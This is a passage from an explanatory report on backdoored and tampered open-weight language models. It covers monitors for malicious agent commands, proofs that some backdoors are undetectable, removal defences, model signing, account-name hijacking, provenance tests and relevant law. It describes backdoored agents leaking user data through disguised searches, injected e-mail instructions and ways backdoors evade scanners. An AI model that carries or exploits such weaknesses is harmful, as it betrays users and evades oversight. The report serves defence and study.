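The researchers recommend Qwen3.5-2B, which is open-weight and can run locally. At its error rate, it would raise about nine false alarms a day for an agent that issues 500 legitimate commands daily. Its perfect detection rate is limited evidence because all the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues also cite a study in which backdoored agents sent out user data through disguised search requests and the tested guardrails failed to stop them.

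This approach is the most relevant to the small firm, since it would work the same way whether the weakness came from altered weights, a malicious template or ordinary training. The firm's case would still be harder to detect than SilentCall, because forwarding a file is a normal task for an e-mail assistant, while uploading credentials to an unknown account looks dangerous in itself. The monitor would have to determine whether anyone at the firm had asked for the file to be forwarded. A judge that reads the whole conversation would also read the attacker's e-mail, which might mislead it too.

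### What cryptography proves

Better scanners would not necessarily solve the problem. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical test will find. Their definition compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

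|P[D(backdoored) = 1] − P[D(honest) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

D = 1 means the test raises an alarm. n measures the security level, much like the length of an encryption key, and ε(n) shrinks extremely fast as n grows. "Efficient" limits the tester's computing time, so a tester with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor.

The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see.

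An attacker can add a check to any classifier for a digital signature hidden in the input, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer only if the signature is valid. A tester who has access only to inputs and outputs, and doesn't have the secret key, can't produce a valid signature and therefore can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof of this result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. It doesn't guarantee that the check is hidden from someone who can examine the model's internals.

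**Access to all the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only two types of simple model, both with a first layer of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker plants the backdoor by drawing these numbers from a slightly different distribution, then trains the rest of the model honestly. For models based on random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem related to modern encryption is hard to solve. For small neural networks with one hidden layer, it assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve.

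Neither result shows that every backdoor in a real language model is undetectable. The first doesn't cover testers who have the weights, as every user of an open-weight model does, and the second doesn't cover large language models. Both also concern backdoors designed to be undetectable, while someone who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples has no guarantee that the backdoor will be undetectable. For example, Microsoft found that part of a trigger could activate a backdoor, but the backdoor in the proof requires the complete digital signature.

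*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) later brought the idea closer to language models. It describes how to build cryptographic checks into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that even a tester who can read every weight can't make the backdoor activate. But the tester might notice that some weights look unusual, so this property is weaker than undetectability.

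### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved this for some cases in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, also from 2024. A simple example is a task in which the correct answer is a linear function f of the input. For any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user can therefore ask the suspect model about x + r and about r, instead of about x. Adding r scrambles any trigger in x, and the user can still work out the right answer for x from the two answers. Repeating this with different values of r reduces the effect of occasional errors. The method works only if the correct answers are known to follow such a mathematical rule, and no comparable rule is known for replying to e-mails.

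Researchers try to remove backdoors from language models through further training. Matsuoka reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well, helped remove backdoors whose triggers were unknown. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also describe attempts to remove such backdoors.

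Removal can be incomplete or damage the model, as the other three defences in the BadBone experiment show. After NAD, which retrains the model on clean data, the attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time. CLP disabled the backdoor in the one model the researchers tried it on, but reduced accuracy on the user's task from 77.5% to 52.1%. D-BR left the backdoor in place and reduced accuracy to 13.9%. The researchers could check whether the backdoor still worked because they had the trigger. A deployer without it can measure the loss of accuracy but can't confirm that the backdoor is gone.

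### What a clean scan entitles a user to believe

A clean scan is evidence that the scanned file doesn't contain the kind of tampering the tool can find. The result may not hold for a compressed copy or for the same weights with another chat template. It should also reassure a user less if the tool covers only a small share of possible tampering.

As an illustration, suppose that one model in 1,000 has a planted weakness and that half of these weaknesses use a fixed trigger. A scanner finds 90% of the fixed triggers, none of the other weaknesses, and never raises a false alarm. It then misses 55% of the planted weaknesses, so

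P(planted | clean scan) = (0.001 × 0.55) / (0.001 × 0.55 + 0.999) ≈ 1 / 1,800

In this example, the scan reduces the risk by a little less than half, and even a scanner that found every fixed trigger would only halve it. Nobody knows the true shares.

Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. For the small firm, a clean result would make it less likely that a secret phrase triggers a fixed response. It would not show whether the assistant obeys instructions in white text, which the firm can test more directly by sending e-mails containing them to a test mailbox. Nor would it justify letting the assistant send client files without anyone's approval.

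## Records that can establish where a model came from

A deployer who can't find tampering by examining a model can look for evidence of its history. That evidence ranges from a file's hash, which anyone can check in minutes, to repeating the full training, which few organisations can afford. The kinds that are easiest to check identify a file and whoever released it. Evidence about what the model learned is rarer and costs much more to produce.

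### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one weight or one word of the chat template produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a deployer's copy has the same hash as the publisher's original, the files are therefore identical. When the Mir2k account replaced its clean templates with malicious ones in November, the hashes of its files must have changed, and anyone who had recorded the earlier hashes could have noticed.

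A hash is useful only if it comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, since whoever uploads a malicious file can publish its correct hash beside it. Digital signatures address this by linking the hash to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Publishers can use it with Sigstore, a public service that works with temporary keys, so that nobody has to guard one for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process, which runs roughly as follows:

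1. The publisher's signing program calculates the hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and soon expires.
3. The program signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
4. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry along with the model.
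5. The user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

The user has to know which identity to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own identity and the signature will be valid. The public log offers some protection against misuse of a company's name, because the company can watch it for signatures an insider made without permission.

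A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show how the model was trained, because the signing software calculates it from the finished files alone. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who plants a backdoor while compressing a model can sign the result as easily as an honest modifier can. The OpenSSF standard has an optional section for further details, where Maruseac and colleagues hope to include the sources of the training data. A signature would then show who made a statement about the data, but not whether the statement is true.

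Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and keep editing templates and settings afterwards. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this, but developers rarely do so on open model hubs.

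Some large companies have adopted model signing. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue, NGC, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model site Kaggle has also integrated the standard. Users have been slower to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking at download is still a manual step, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can automate it.

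The available figures on signing at Hugging Face are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" mark. Both studies looked at signatures on individual changes to a repository and predate the OpenSSF standard, so signing could be more common now.

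### When an account name changes hands

Without a signature, people tend to trust the name of the account that offers the model. That trust can be misplaced even if the original owner was honest. Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deletes an account, anyone can re-register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that requests the model by name then downloads the replacement.

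If the owner deletes the account, software that needs the model stops working for a while, which may alert someone. The change is harder to notice if the owner first transfers the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests to the new address and the software keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection ends and the same requests deliver the attacker's model without interruption.

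The researchers tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. Both services deployed the uploaded model, and the researchers later removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that anyone could register. The demonstrations used conventional malicious code, but an attacker could deliver a model with a planted weakness or an altered template in the same way.

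Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the general risk remained. They advise developers to request a specific version by its commit identifier as well as by name. Hugging Face's version-control software calculates this identifier from the repository's contents, so an attacker's replacement has a different one and the download fails. This protects a deployer against a later swap, but not against a model that was malicious when first downloaded.

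### What publishers and modifiers declare

Model cards and "base model" labels depend on the honesty and care of whoever fills them in, and most models on Hugging Face list neither a parent nor a training dataset. Even an accurate label can omit details needed to verify it. Liu and Tsai examined a small Qwen3.5 model that one modifier offered in 23 compressed versions. When they repeated the compression using only the named type, they reproduced none of the 23 files, because the modifier had stored some parts of the model at a different precision from the standard recipe and had not mentioned this on the page. After they copied these settings from the files, all 23 matched exactly.

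An AI bill of materials is a more structured declaration that lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software, in a machine-readable format, usually CycloneDX or SPDX. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with such lists can quickly find which of its models used it. But the entries are still only claims. Sharif, who has drafted a proposed internet standard for model records, notes that both formats document a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification.

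SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record includes the identity of the build system, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components used. For a model, such a record could link the hash of the finished weights to the hashes of the training program and the dataset. An investigator could later confirm that a particular dataset matched the one on record.

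How much a record proves depends on who controls the build system. A record from an independent service is evidence against a publisher who lies about the data. If the publisher trains the model on its own computers and issues the record itself, the record is only the publisher's signed statement. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that neither SLSA records nor bills of materials show which site distributed a file.

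These records are also incomplete for compressed models. Liu and Tsai say that SLSA's general fields could hold the missing details about how a model was compressed, but whoever compresses the model doesn't have to provide them. There is no good count of how many published models come with a bill of materials or an SLSA record.

### Repeating the compression

A deployer can check one declared step by repeating it. If the small firm compressed the publisher's weights itself and got exactly the weights in the stranger's file, it would know that the stranger had done nothing to the weights except compress them.

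Liu and Tsai tried this on four repositories from one modifier, each with a 4-bit and an 8-bit file. The modifier was unusually open, publishing the full-precision weights, the calibration data and the version of the compression software. Using only this information, the researchers reproduced none of the 4-bit files. After they added the unlisted precision settings and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The remaining file came from an older version of the software, and they never found the conditions that produced it.

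Modifiers run the model on sample text to produce calibration data, which measures how much each part of the model matters. When the researchers recalculated this data from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. Using the recalculated data changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. Anyone who wants others to verify a compressed file therefore also has to publish the original calibration data.

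Accepting small differences would be risky for a verifier, even though honest copies made on different computers also differ slightly. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, a tolerance wide enough for the differences the researchers measured between honest copies would also allow about two million scattered changes. A few well-chosen changes can be enough to alter a model's behavior. The researchers made small edits to the weights for a single word, which caused a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the edit.

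A verifier could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for up to 148 of the 198 popular repositories in the survey. Many more exact checks would therefore be possible if modifiers recorded the remaining settings. A single compiler setting made the tested computers agree on almost all files, but as of September 2026 it was not the default in llama.cpp, the most common compression software.

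Even when the weights match exactly, a deployer must compare the chat template separately, because the comparison covered only the weights. An exact match also can't reveal an attack in which someone prepares the full-precision weights so that the model misbehaves after compression, because the compression itself is done normally.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

When a page lists no parent, or one that seems doubtful, researchers can often infer the parent from the model itself. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this by comparing answers. To test whether a model g descends from a model f, they proceed as follows:

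1. They choose several control models that serve a similar purpose to f but are not ancestors of g.
2. They give all the models the same T short prompts, which they choose so that the next token is not obvious, and record each model's most likely next token.
3. They calculate μ, the share of prompts on which f and g choose the same token. They do the same for g and each control model, which gives μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
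4. For each control model, they test whether μ is higher than μᵢ by more than chance would explain.
5. They conclude that g descends from f only if f passes the test against every control model.

The test in the fourth step uses the standard formula for comparing two shares,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

where p is the average of μ and μᵢ. As an illustration, suppose that with 3,000 prompts g agrees with f 42% of the time and with a control model 40% of the time. Then z is about 1.6, and chance alone would produce such a gap about 6% of the time, which is just over the usual limit of 5%. If g agreed with f 60% of the time, z would be about 15, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Because several tests give several opportunities for error, the researchers also tighten the limit. With m control models, the smallest of the m probabilities must be below 0.05/m, the next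 below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

The researchers tested the method on two collections totaling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs. When they checked for one particular parent, as a deployer can when the base model is named, almost every positive result was correct. The choice of control models had a large effect. With only four, chosen at random, the share of correct results fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers did not test the method against people who modify a model and try to hide its origin.

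Many models have more than one ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly removes the candidate most similar to the model being traced until none of the rest stands out, then reports the removed models as possible ancestors. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average.

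Anyone who has both sets of weights can run a more powerful test. Publishers start training from random numbers, and two models that started from different ones remain statistically independent even if their publishers used the same data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the fact that the hidden units in a layer, its internal calculating elements, have no natural order. Someone can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, the actual order of the units in the first should match the second no better than a shuffled order does. If one descends from the other, the actual order matches far better. With T shuffled copies, the probability of such a match by chance is roughly

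(1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

Tests based on this idea identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after its release.

A dishonest modifier can defeat this version by shuffling the copied model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, but in their experiments it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after they had retrained whole layers from scratch.

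*Who Built This Model?* (2026) instead compares broad mathematical patterns in models' weights, and *modelDNA* also tries to identify which models were combined to make a merged model. These are research tools, and Hugging Face still relies on people who modify a model to name the model they started from.

A model can pass a lineage test and still have been tampered with, because a good test has to recognise a descendant despite changes. The BadEngram attack changed far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning does, and replacing only the chat template changes none. With a lineage test, the small firm could identify which original to compare its copy with. If a flaw were later found in that original, the firm would also know that its assistant might be affected.

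### Publishing or proving the training

The most complete record is the training data. A few publishers release it, or the tools to rebuild it, together with their training code and intermediate versions of the model. The best-known examples are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Outsiders can search the training data of these models for examples that reward a model for obeying injected text.

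Poisoned documents would be hard to find in pretraining data. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up about one token in 60 million. Fine-tuning data is far smaller and easier to search, and it contained the poisoned examples in the experiments on prompt injection.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the published data is what the publisher used. They would have to repeat the training, which costs about as much as the original run and would probably not give identical weights. Even the calibration measurements in the compression experiment, which require only running a model, differed between two kinds of processor.

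Proof-of-training schemes try to make this check cheaper. *Proof-of-Learning*, a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues, proposed that the publisher save intermediate versions of the model along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier then repeats a few of these stretches and checks that the results are close enough. Such spot checks work poorly against a small amount of tampering. If the publisher falsified m of N stretches and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

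1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Liu and Tsai use the same formula for checking parts of a compressed file. With 10 falsified stretches out of 10,000, repeating 100 gives about a 10% chance of detection. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat about 2,600, a quarter of the whole training. The tolerance for small differences is a further weakness, and *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed that attackers could exploit it to forge records for less than the cost of honest training.

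Cryptographic proofs avoid this tolerance. The publisher proves mathematically that each training step followed the rules, without revealing the data or the weights. The main obstacle is computing time. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the proof for one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights, and even a small language model has hundreds of times as many. Special processors can instead sign a statement of which program they ran on which inputs. This takes much less computation, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

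All these schemes can prove that a publisher used a certain dataset, but not that the dataset is clean, so an honest publisher who trained on poisoned data would pass. Semgrep compares the problem to the compiler in Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which secretly inserted a backdoor into the programs it built, including new versions of itself, even though its source code looked clean. A model can similarly pick up a weakness from an older model used to write its training examples.

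### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

These limits matter to the debate over what publishers should have to release before they can call a model open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition, adopted in October 2024, requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Supporters argued that publishers often can't legally share data such as medical records or copyrighted text, and that a stricter rule would exclude useful models trained on it. Critics replied that nobody can properly study or change a model without its data.

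*Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a forum post criticizing a draft of the definition, makes the case on security grounds. It argues that businesses can use models from companies such as Meta and Mistral because these companies have reputations to lose and their models have so many users that someone would discover certain flaws. Little-known developers offer neither assurance, so users would need to inspect the data. The post compares a model without its data to old freeware, which people ran without being able to see the source code.

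The argument is strong when an outsider poisoned the data before an honest publisher used it, because others might find the problem once the data was published. It is weaker when the publisher is dishonest, since they could leave out the poisoned examples, or when someone modifies the model later, since the published data would not show the changes. The post also cites ShadowLogic, but that method plants a backdoor by directly editing the model's stored sequence of calculations, so it would leave no trace in the training data. A data requirement would have made some weaknesses easier to find without making the small firm's copy trustworthy.

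### Which record would expose which tampering

The table assumes that the record exists and that someone checks it.

| Tampering | What could expose it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A re-uploader changes the chat template | The publisher's hash or signature, if it covers the template; a comparison with the publisher's template | A signature on the weights alone; the re-uploader's own signature; a lineage test |
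| A modifier changes the weights | For a copy that someone claims only to have compressed, an exact repetition of the compression; for a fine-tuned model, the modifier's training data and a proof of training | The modifier's own signature; a lineage test; the original publisher's training data |
| An outsider poisons a dataset before release | The published training data, if someone recognises the bad examples; a bill of materials can then identify other models that used the dataset | The publisher's signature; a lineage test; a proof of training, which would only confirm that the publisher used the data |
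| The publisher plants the weakness deliberately | The published training data, if it includes the poisoned examples; a proof of training or a full repetition, if the publisher left them out | The publisher's signature, model card and self-issued build record; an exact repetition of the compression |

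## What publishers and modifiers owe

Most records that could expose tampering exist only if a publisher or modifier chooses to create them. Lawmakers now require some disclosure from companies that train large models, and many countries criminalize sabotage. But someone who alters a model with a cheap fine-tune or a new chat template has almost no legal duty to describe the change.

### What licences disclaim

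The licence is often the only agreement between a publisher and someone who downloads its model. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Both licences were originally written for ordinary software. Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. All three licences provide the model "as is", with no promise that it is safe or fit for any purpose.

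| Licence | Liability for damage | What a modifier must state when republishing |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Excluded, even for negligence, except where the law requires it, for example for deliberate acts | That they changed the files |
| MIT | Excluded for any claim, with no stated exception | Nothing about changes |
| Llama 3.3 Community License | Excluded for lost profits and indirect damage | That the model is built with Llama, but nothing about changes |

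Among these licences' terms, Apache's rule on changed files comes closest to requiring a history. A modifier can satisfy it with a short notice that doesn't explain what changed. If the modifier omits the notice, the original publisher can claim a breach of the licence, but the person who downloaded the copy usually can't.

These clauses give an honest publisher considerable protection against claims from a business user whose assistant obeyed an injected instruction. They generally don't protect someone who planted the weakness, because many legal systems don't let people exclude liability for harm they cause on purpose. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury, and section 276 of the German Civil Code forbids releasing someone in advance from liability for intentional acts. The lack of a stated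 exception in the MIT licence therefore gives a saboteur little extra protection.

A licence also binds only the people who accept it. In the small firm's case, the client whose files the assistant forwarded never agreed to any disclaimer. If the unknown account's owner had knowingly described a retrained model as a plain compressed copy, the firm could argue that it relied on a lie. The firm would still have to find the owner and prove what they knew.

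### Planting a weakness as a crime

In the United States, the main provision is section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

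The files from the Mir2k account, which carried a Windows trojan, fit this description well. A model that forwards confidential files fits it less clearly, since the firm still has its originals and nothing has stopped working. A prosecutor might instead use the part of the Act that covers obtaining information from a computer without authorization. The Act also covers attempts, so a planted weakness could in principle lead to a charge before anyone exploited it.

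Article 7 of the European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access or data interference, if the maker or distributor intends someone to use them that way. No damage has to occur. The maximum sentence in national law must be at least two years.

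The word "primarily" could cause difficulty, because a defendant could argue that crime was never the main purpose of a backdoored assistant that answers ordinary questions almost all the time. A prosecutor could reply that the poisoned fine-tuning that adapted the model had no purpose other than crime. It is also arguable whether a file of weights is a program, although a malicious chat template clearly contains one.

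Identifying the uploader is usually a bigger obstacle than interpreting the statute. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face under an invented name, and the reports on November's malicious files identified two accounts without naming the people behind them. Investigators would need the host's login records, which may lead only to a disposable e-mail address or to a country that doesn't cooperate. If they find the uploader, they must still prove intent, which is harder for altered weights than for a malicious template. A modifier whose weights contain a backdoor can say, perhaps truthfully, that it came from a poisoned dataset.

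### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications.

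A provider is whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. If a company uploads its model to someone else's repository, the provider is therefore the company, not the repository. The Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limit this to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who shares a model with no business purpose may fall outside the rules altogether.

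The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which postponed many rules for high-risk systems. The regulation did not change the duties in Article 53, as the European Commission's *Article 53* shows. The table lists those duties and related ones in Articles 54 and 55.

| Duty of the provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
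| Technical documentation, given to authorities on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

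To qualify for the open-source exemption, a publisher must release the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission treats a licence as too restrictive if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires this above 700 million monthly users, so models released under it would not qualify on this reading.

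The exemption assumes that publishing the weights and basic information already makes a model highly transparent. The European Commission acknowledges that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data used to train or modify the model, so it keeps the training summary mandatory. But the exemption still removes some of the most useful information for someone worried about a planted weakness. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the documentation for companies building on a model must cover where its training data came from and how the provider selected it. A company that builds on an exempt open model has no right to receive this information.

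The public summary is a weak substitute. It might name a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned, which would help people trace affected models, but it probably wouldn't list a few hundred bad examples. Compliance has also been poor. In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

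### Extra security duties for the largest models

The last row of the table applies to providers of models with systemic risk, even if the models are open-source. These are models capable enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in full, requires these providers to test their models with simulated attacks and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Good security could stop an intruder from altering the weights before release, but it can't protect copies that other people alter afterwards. The testing duty concerns systemic risks, so a provider might include prompt injection in its tests, but the article doesn't mention it.

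Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The theft of one client's files would probably qualify only as a breach of those rules, if it qualified at all.

Another duty depends on how a customer uses the model. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with its model supplier about the information and technical access it needs. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts free and open-source components from this rule, but expressly not general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for recruitment systems. It is unclear how the rule would work for a model that anyone can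 download without contacting its publisher. An assistant that drafts e-mails would probably not count as high-risk.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In October 2026, the Commission's page on the amended Article 53 still linked to the guidelines.

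A common approximation shows how high this line is. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per weight to run the model and four more to calculate the adjustments. When a modifier continues training all the weights of the same model, N is unchanged. The modifier's share is therefore

(6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original

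In other words, the modifier has to train on a third as much text as the publisher did. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold for that model is about 5 trillion. The table compares that threshold with the two poisoning experiments described earlier, assuming 500 tokens per example and three passes through the data.

| Training of an 8-billion-weight model | Tokens processed | Approximate FLOP | Compared with the one-third line |
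|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
| The one-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | Equal |
| 100,000 examples, as in the triggered attack by Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 1/33,000 |
| 1,100 examples, as in PoisonedAlign | 1.65 million | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ | About 1/3,000,000 |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumed length of the examples. PoisonedAlign took about 0.7 GPU-hours per model. Even a chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would complete 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, about 1/95,000 of the threshold, which would take the same chip more than seven years to reach.

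If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Both experiments would still be thousands of times too small to reach that limit.

Some modifications exceed the threshold. For example, the modified Llama 2 mentioned earlier was trained on another 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the about 2 trillion Meta had used. But the European Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

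Neither ordinary compression nor a new chat template involves training, so both fall far below the one-third threshold. That threshold is only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could depart from it in an unusual case. A planted weakness would rarely be such a case, since the poisoned models in the experiments kept nearly the same benchmark scores as their clean counterparts.

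A modifier who did become a provider would have to document only the modification and the new training data. That record would be useful from an honest company, but a dishonest one could omit the poisoned examples, at the risk of a fine as well as prosecution.

### What nobody has to report

Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a publisher to report how often its model obeys injected instructions or to state that the model has no backdoor. Under the open-source exemption, a publisher does have to describe the model's limitations, which arguably include poor resistance to injection, but the guidelines don't specify a test for it or a figure to report.

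Both requirements have practical limits. No publisher could honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoors, because scanners miss many kinds and the publisher may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. It could truthfully declare only that it planted none and found none with certain tools. An attack success rate is easier to produce, but a publisher can make it look low by testing with weak attacks. Requiring publishers to report the rate would be of little use unless they all tested against the same attacks, and they could then train their models to resist those attacks specifically.

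Besides the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and product liability rules can apply to products that contain a model. These laws mainly concern the companies that sell those products.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to publish information. California's AB 2013 covers training data, while its SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover severe risks from the most powerful models. The table describes the California laws as enacted and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely.

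| Law | Whom it covers | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, including those who substantially modify one | A summary of the training datasets, including their sources and whether they contain synthetic data |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
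| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, with similar thresholds | A safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out nearly everyone who could plant a weakness in a downloaded model file. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, took only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a larger model isn't covered either, unless their own training reaches California's threshold.

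SB 53 is also narrow in subject matter. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so an e-mail assistant that leaks files is far outside its scope. The law does require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized modification, which could cover an insider who plants a backdoor before release. No comparable requirement applies to copies that other people publish later.

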